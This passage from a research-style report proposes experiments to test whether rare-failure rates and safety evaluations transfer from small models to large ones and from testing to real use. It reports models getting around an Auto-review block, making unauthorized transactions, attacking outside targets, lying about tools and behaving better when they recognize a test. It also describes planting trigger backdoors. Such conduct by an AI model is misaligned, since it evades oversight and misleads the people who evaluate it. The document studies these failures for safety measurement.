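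OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe. Each run begins just after a block. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did, which Reichherzer and colleagues cite as 0.0%. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without an attempt would still allow a rate of up to 0.3%. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

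A broader test in the same card did find failures. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret credential without permission. The monitor flagged 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, 100,000 such tasks would produce about 63 serious flags, with a 95% range of roughly 43 to 88. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

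### What changes between the test and use

Developers often choose test prompts because earlier models handled them badly, so the resulting rates are far higher than those in real use. No single correction factor can fix this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Unwanted content | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate in real conversations |
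|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.11% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |

The failure rate on difficult prompts is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,000 times for violence. For non-violent crime, results on the difficult prompts suggest no problem, but the model does fail in use.

Failure rates also depend on the model's instructions. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When its instructions stated when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. The same instructions reduced Astra's rate only from 6.8% to 4.3%, so a correction measured on one model may not work as well on another. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be available. Astra attacked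 outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Many tests also leave out the filters that surround a deployed model. If a filter stops 99% of harmful answers, the rate that users see could be a hundredth of the measured rate. But a filter may be least likely to catch the unusual failures that safety training missed.

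Agents add another step to the calculation, because a session can involve hundreds of actions. If each action has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm, a session with 200 actions has a chance of about 0.2%. But independence is doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed the Auto-review test by retrying nearly the same command, so one obstacle can lead to several violations in the same session. A rate per action then predicts total violations correctly but overstates the number of sessions affected.

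The rate can also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for several OpenAI models and found that, in the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, may explain part of the variation within a deployment.

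### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real tasks as tests, its failure rate will be 0.01% in testing and 0.95% in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate of the 0.01% rate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate in real use.

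Those recognition rates are realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional tests, and also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one without being asked. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test appeared in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs in tests for cheating, and 0.018% of real conversations.

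In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's output showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's output showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for Astra's advantage, but it doesn't rule out awareness that is absent from the output. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found statements showing awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

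OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation. A small model could therefore behave the same in tests and in deployment while a large one does not, and experiments on the small model would not reveal this.

### Forecasts checked after release

In December 2025, OpenAI described safety evaluations built from real users' conversations with its models. Williams and colleagues then tested whether such evaluations predict failure rates after release. They took random conversations with an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. A judge model checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge checked the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3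 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They improved the simulation afterwards and registered new forecasts, but did so before they looked at the real rates. Some of the results, per 100,000 answers, were:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
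|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the whole series of models. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. That forecast was 21 times too low. All five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

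The published rates imply a cross-event dispersion of about 0.35 powers of ten for the 20 forecasts. That is better than the 0.6 to 3.1 of the activation-based methods on small transformers, but these failures are also at least several times more common than the most common targets in that benchmark. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives nearly the same dispersion, about 0.33. The simulation also showed no overall advantage over this assumption in the registered comparison. It was more useful when rates changed. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

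The simulation also did better than forecasts based on difficult prompts. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. It also predicted the rates themselves more accurately for GPT-5.4, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

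To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate new answers to real conversations from its own deployment. The model and prompts were the same as in those conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the difference arose mainly because the simulation used different software from the live service to generate answers. They have since fixed this mismatch.

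Tools are harder to reproduce, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. In a separate study of coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The corresponding rate for Astra was 42.6%.

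Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for OpenAI's models were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which rarely appear in WildChat.

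All of these comparisons involve failures common enough to count. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for the bias. This is a form of importance sampling, so it could miss the same failures as other importance sampling methods. No one has yet checked a forecast made this way against the rate observed after release.

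## Experiments that would test transfer

Nobody has tested all three claims on a single series of models. The measurement protocols in the proposed programme come from named sources. Any design, threshold, price or calculation without a named source is a new proposal.

### Choosing a model ladder

Two public models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalysed four public training runs and warns that model family, size, data, recipe, data order and training randomness all vary together. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) calls suites trained on identical data scarce. Three open families come close enough to be useful:

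| Family | Sizes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters | Same tokenizer, data and data order at every size | Older recipe, no official post-trained versions |
| OLMo 2 | Four, from 1 to 32 billion | Public data, and post-trained versions of each size | Larger sizes trained on more tokens |
| Qwen2.5 | Seven, from 0.5 to 72 billion | Largest top model of the three families | Training data not public |

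The Pythia models are the best place to start. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran all of them in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in their training. The target event depends on which of two scores is higher, and rounding can decide a near tie, so the event's definition should specify the numerical precision.

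OLMo 2 suits a second round of experiments with a more recent training recipe. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to study scale within one family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes Qwen2.5 in a similar comparison across families and sizes. The newer post-trained Qwen3 models are less suitable. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the eight-billion-parameter version learned from the outputs of a much larger Qwen3 model, so a comparison across sizes would also measure the effect of that training.

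Researchers could also train a ladder themselves. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of models with a different architecture, computes the order of its training data from a single seed, so every size sees the same tokens at the same step and anyone can rebuild the order later. Small ladders are cheap to train. For example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained three models on pre-1918 Polish texts for about $104, using one rented graphics processor for 145 hours.

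### Separating depth, width and post-training

Some existing pairs of Pythia models differ mainly in depth or mainly in width. The models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters are both 2,048 wide, but the smaller has 16 layers and the larger 24. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, but the larger is twice as wide.

Custom models would give a cleaner comparison. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) trained 11 models with almost exactly 20 million parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 1,276 to 20 layers of width 296. Prediction error on held-out text fell by 18% over the whole range, but by only about 1% between eight and 20 layers, so a tester could exchange width for depth within those limits with hardly any change in prediction error.

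A grid of custom models could also test the conjecture by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues that estimation error depends on the ratio of depth to width. If it holds for transformers, estimation error should be about the same for a model with four layers of width 512 as for one with eight layers of width 1,024. Training 27 small models (three runs for each combination of three depths and three widths) would cost about $940 at the average cost of the Polish models.

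The simplest way to test the effect of post-training is to compare the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters before and after it. If post-training shifts an estimator's bias by the same amount at both sizes, researchers can measure the shift on the small model. Otherwise, they would have to measure it at each size.

### Repeating the benchmark at each size

The random-input test can follow Wu and Hilton closely, using the same eight input distributions, with four reserved for the final test, and the same budget of 65,536 runs per estimate. The search temperatures need retuning at each model size, using common tokens whose probabilities take little compute to measure.

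The experiment needs two sets of target tokens. The tokens used to compare estimators should be equally rare in every model, because QLD's bias grows with rarity and a change in rarity could look like an effect of model size. Comparing failure rates requires using the same tokens in every model, even if their probabilities differ greatly. A pilot run should check that there are enough tokens in the right probability range, since there may be fewer in larger models.

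All models should receive the same random inputs, so that the tester can see whether a failure has the same causes in two models as well as the same rate. Suppose a particular token gets the highest score on 100 of a billion inputs in each model. If the causes were unrelated, the two sets of 100 would almost certainly have no input in common. An overlap of 60 would show that the models mostly fail for the same reasons.

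A billion runs produce about 100 hits for an event of probability 10⁻⁷, so the reference estimate has a standard error of about 10%. A run takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a billion 30-token inputs take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations on the largest Pythia model. Running all ten model sizes on all eight distributions takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. On an Nvidia H100 processor working at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, this would take about 8,300 hours and cost $21,000 at $2.50 an hour. Full 32-bit arithmetic could cost 15 times as much. A cheaper approach is to run everything in 16-bit and repeat in 32-bit only the inputs on which a target token's score is just above or just below the highest score among the other tokens.

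For each estimator and size, the tester would record the whole error profile. The tester could copy Parulekar and Liu's design, which has 24 targets per setting, spread evenly over levels of rarity, and five runs for each target. But run-to-run variation made up so little of the error that two runs for each of 60 targets would be a better use of the same 120 runs. Estimates of zero have no logarithm, and dropping them would make the searches look more accurate than they are. The median error can include them as the lowest values, as long as they make up less than half of the estimates.

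GA-AMLS may have to be run on fewer targets. It took 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model, and most of its computation is multiplying activations by the matrix that converts them to token scores. That matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, so on the largest Pythia model, which is ten times as wide, each estimate could take more than an hour on the same hardware.

The strongest part of the test is a prediction made in advance. Researchers would fit the trend in each part of the error profile using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, publish predictions for the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models, and only then measure those two. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses a similar split for ordinary test scores, fitting on models of 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and predicting the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion.

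### How many events are enough

Suppose an estimator's errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten across events. With 50 independent events on each of two models, the difference between the two models' average errors has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 powers of ten. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 standard errors, or 0.56 powers of ten.

| Events per model | Detectable shift in bias (powers of ten) | As a factor |
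|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.3 |

To support transfer, the tester should choose a tolerable difference in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it, because failing to detect a shift does not show that there is none. If the bias is unchanged, about 70 events per model give the tester an 80% chance of showing that it differs by less than half a power of ten. The same number is enough to show that the dispersion differs by less than a factor of 1.5 and, if the share of zeros is about 20%, that this share differs by less than 20 percentage points.

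These figures assume independent events, but tokens tested on the same input distribution may share errors. If 50 tokens come from five distributions and errors within each have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 tokens give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The detectable shift then rises to nearly a factor of nine (0.94 powers of ten). *HiBayES* (2025) provides multilevel statistical models for evaluation data grouped this way.

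A difference between two models could also come from chance in training rather than from size. *Signal and Noise* includes 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten trained from different random starting points and ten on differently ordered data. Training them took 23,000 processor hours, so repeating this with 12-billion-parameter models would take a great deal of compute. If an estimator's bias varies between such repeats with a standard deviation of 0.2 powers of ten, a comparison of one small and one large model can detect a shift due to size only if it is at least 0.97 powers of ten, even with 50 independent events from each model.

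### Does a correction carry over?

Wu and Hilton's correction needs known answers, which are available for small models. The test is whether constants fitted on a small model improve the estimates on a larger one. On the larger model, the tester would compare four versions of each estimate:

- the raw estimate
- the estimate after a correction fitted on the small model
- the estimate after a correction fitted on the large model's common events
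- the estimate after a correction fitted on the large model's own rare events, as the best achievable result

Fitted constants can turn even useless estimates into a good constant guess, so the correction should have to beat a constant that is also fitted on the small model. The test should also include some events with probabilities outside the benchmark's range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

A correction for average bias can help only so much. Suppose errors on the small model average one power of ten too high, with a standard deviation of one, and the larger model has exactly the same error profile. A raw estimate of 10⁻⁶ then becomes 10⁻⁷ after correction. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and all levels of rarity were equally plausible beforehand, the 95% range depends on the dispersion as follows:

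| Dispersion (powers of ten) | 95% range around a corrected estimate of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 0.6, the lowest in the benchmark | 7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 3.1, the highest in the benchmark | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.1 |

Collecting more data on the small model would not narrow these ranges, because they come from differences between events rather than uncertainty about the average. Only a better estimator, or a correction that uses some known feature of each event, would help.

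The corrected estimate can also mislead anyone who needs the expected number of failures. With a dispersion of one power of ten, the median is 10⁻⁷, but the average is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ because the high values contribute most of it. Over a billion uses, that average gives about 1,400 failures, compared with 100 if the median is used. The raw estimate of 10⁻⁶ happens to be closer to the average than the corrected one.

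If the bias changes with model size, the correction can make estimates worse. When estimates for the small model are ten times too high on average, dividing by ten improves estimates for the large model only if they are more than √10 (about three) times too high. If they are ten times too low, the correction makes them a hundred times too low.

### Do the rates carry over?

To test the rate claim, the tester measures the same events in models of every size, fits a trend to the smaller models and predicts the rates in the largest. The tester should compare this prediction with a baseline that assumes each rate stays the same. That baseline can be hard to beat, as it was in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. If both are accurate, the rates carry over roughly unchanged.

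A simple way to compare the trend with the baseline is to count how often the trend's prediction is closer to the measured rate on a logarithmic scale. If the trend is closer for 70% of events, about 50 independent events are needed for an 80% chance of showing that it is better, and about 200 are needed if it is closer for 60%.

The tester should choose the events without looking at the large model. Keeping only events with enough failures to count in both models would remove the failures that became much rarer and make the rates look more stable than they are. An event with no failures should stay in the data with its upper bound of 3/n. If the tester selects events by their rates in the small model, they should use half of the runs to select events and the other half to measure the rates. Otherwise, the rates of events that qualified by chance will seem to change in the next model.

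The test should also cover whole answers, not just single tokens. The table gives the cost of observing 100 failures in an eight-billion-parameter model that writes 100 tokens per answer. The costs are based on a speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second (about a tenth of an H100's peak) and a price of $2.50 an hour.

| Failure rate | Completions | Operations | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
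| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 44 | $110 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 440 | $1,100 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 4,400 | $11,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 440,000 | $1.1 million |

The tester can reuse the same completions for every kind of failure defined on those prompts. But the costs in the table assume efficient software. The code in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* took 0.05 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to generate each ten-token completion from Gemma-2, a rate of only about 10¹² operations per second. At that speed, the costs would be about a hundred times higher.

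Judging the answers costs money and can introduce errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, then 10⁸ completions produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real failures. People can recheck the flagged answers, but there are too many others to recheck for failures that the judge missed.

### Events whose rates are easy to calculate

For some events, researchers can get a precise reference value without counting occurrences. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calculates one for the appearance of a given token by adding up the token's probability at each step. Every completion contributes to the reference values for all tokens in the vocabulary, so these values took only about 3% of the computation for the token experiments.

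The same idea works for several tokens. If three tokens must all appear, the model's probabilities for the last missing token can replace the random draw that would supply it. With 512,000 completions, this gave a standard error of 9% for an event of probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Counting would have found about two occurrences.

Testing completion methods on a ladder therefore takes little compute. At the speed assumed in the table, a million ten-token completions from the largest Pythia model would take about 40 minutes and provide reference values down to about 10⁻⁹. Most of the compute would go to training a separate copy of the model for each event and repeating the estimates. With the published code, training took 45 minutes per event on Gemma-2, and the 64,000 completions used for repeated estimates took about an hour. If those times grow in proportion to model size, testing 70 events on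 all ten Pythia models would take about 1,200 processor hours.

To extend the approach to random inputs, researchers train each model to write an exact sentence whenever the input contains a planted trigger, which is a specific combination of tokens. If the trigger is three particular tokens in fixed positions, and each occurs there independently with probability 1/100, the trigger occurs on average once in a million inputs. If the model then writes the sentence 95% of the time, the trigger contributes 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total failure rate.

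The true rate may be higher than intended, because inputs with only some of the trigger tokens may also produce the sentence. Inputs with exactly two of the three tokens are about 300 times as common as inputs with all three. If they produce the sentence only 1% of the time, they add 3 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the true rate four times the intended one. The tester should therefore measure the rate separately for inputs with zero, one, two and three of the tokens, then weight each rate by how common those inputs are.

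Counting failures is inefficient for inputs with none of the trigger tokens, because ruling out a background rate of 10⁻⁷ among them takes 30 million runs without a failure. If the model samples at temperature 1, the tester can instead use its token probabilities to calculate the chance of the exact sentence on each input. The tester could still miss an unknown type of input that also triggers the sentence, if that type is rare enough.

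Different triggers would test different weaknesses in the search methods. A single token should be easy for a gradient search to find. A trigger that requires two matching tokens should defeat ITGIS, which treats positions separately. If MHIS finds it in small models but not in large ones, the search has become harder even though the true rate is the same. When planting triggers, researchers should use the same number of training examples at each model size, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data.

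### Why a constructed event may be too easy

Unlike a natural failure, which can have many causes, a planted failure has one compact cause. Training on a trigger may also create an unusually clear pattern in the activations. When the failure is a single token, that token's probability is an unusually good guide for the search. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes constructing realistic, rare and verifiable events as a research topic of its own.

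Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a method can work on a constructed task and fail on a more natural version of it. They studied the milestone method, which splits a long task into steps to estimate how often an agent completes it. The tester starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates.

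One test compared the method's estimates with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. When success required completing every step in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Agents could reach the right answer by other routes, which the method ignores. The tasks were mostly sequential, so they should have suited the method.

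The milestone method can also make results look more precise than they are. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. From those 40 attempts per model, the testers calculated that the success rate was below an upper bound of less than one in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the complete task would exclude only rates above about 7%. The tighter bound depends on the prepared starting points resembling the situations an agent reaches by itself, and they may not.

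Researchers can test whether constructed events are a fair substitute for natural failures by comparing the two where natural failures are common enough to count. On one model, they would collect 70 events of each kind, with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and compare the error profiles. If the profiles differ, good results on constructed events of probability 10⁻⁹ would be weak evidence about natural failures. Agreement would make constructed events a more credible guide to natural failures too rare to count, although it could break down in that range.

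### Checking forecasts on fresh traffic

The last experiment requires a deployed model and a company willing to allow testing on its traffic. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent's success probabilities across tasks can change if either the agent or the mix of tasks changes. A failure rate also depends on both, so the experiment should separate the effect of new traffic from the effect of the test environment.

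Before release, the company would publish a forecast with a range for each kind of failure. After release, it would measure three rates for the same model:

1. the rate on old traffic in the test environment
2. the rate on fresh traffic in the test environment
3. the rate on fresh traffic in live use

Any difference between the first and second rates comes from what users ask, while any difference between the second and third comes from the environment, including whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Measurements should continue for several weeks because rates can vary during a deployment.

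Rare failures make the live measurement difficult. Suppose ten million conversations contain 100 failures. An automatic monitor flags 10,000 conversations, and reviewers find 80 of the failures among them. The company also reviews a random 100,000 of the unflagged conversations and will probably find no failures there. By the 3/n rule, the unflagged conversations could contain up to 300 failures, so the total could be from 80 to 380. Even if the company reviewed 1.5 million of them at random, it would find only about three of the 20 missed failures.

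A company that deploys a small and a large version of the same model could also check whether the failure rate changes by the same factor between testing and use in both versions. With 100 failures from each version in each setting, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.75-fold difference between the two factors. If the large model's failure rate rises more, the small model predicts the large model's failure rate in use poorly, even if both have the same rate in tests.

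### Results that would decide each claim

The limits in this table should be fixed before the measurements begin. Results that fall between the two columns would leave a claim undecided.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator carries over | On the largest models, the intervals show a change in bias below 0.5 powers of ten, a change in dispersion below a factor of 1.5 and a change in the share of zeros below 20 points | The interval for at least one of these changes lies entirely beyond its limit |
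| A correction carries over (part of the estimator claim) | Constants from a small model reduce the error on the four reserved input distributions and beat a constant guess | The constants increase the error or do no better than a constant guess |
| The rate carries over | The published trend or the no-change baseline is within a factor of three for at least 80% of events on the largest model | Both miss by more than a factor of ten for at least half of the events |
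| The test carries over | Forecasts are within a factor of two of the rates on fresh traffic over several releases, for failures common enough to count | Forecasts repeatedly miss by more than a factor of ten, or the gap between testing and use clearly differs between small and large models |
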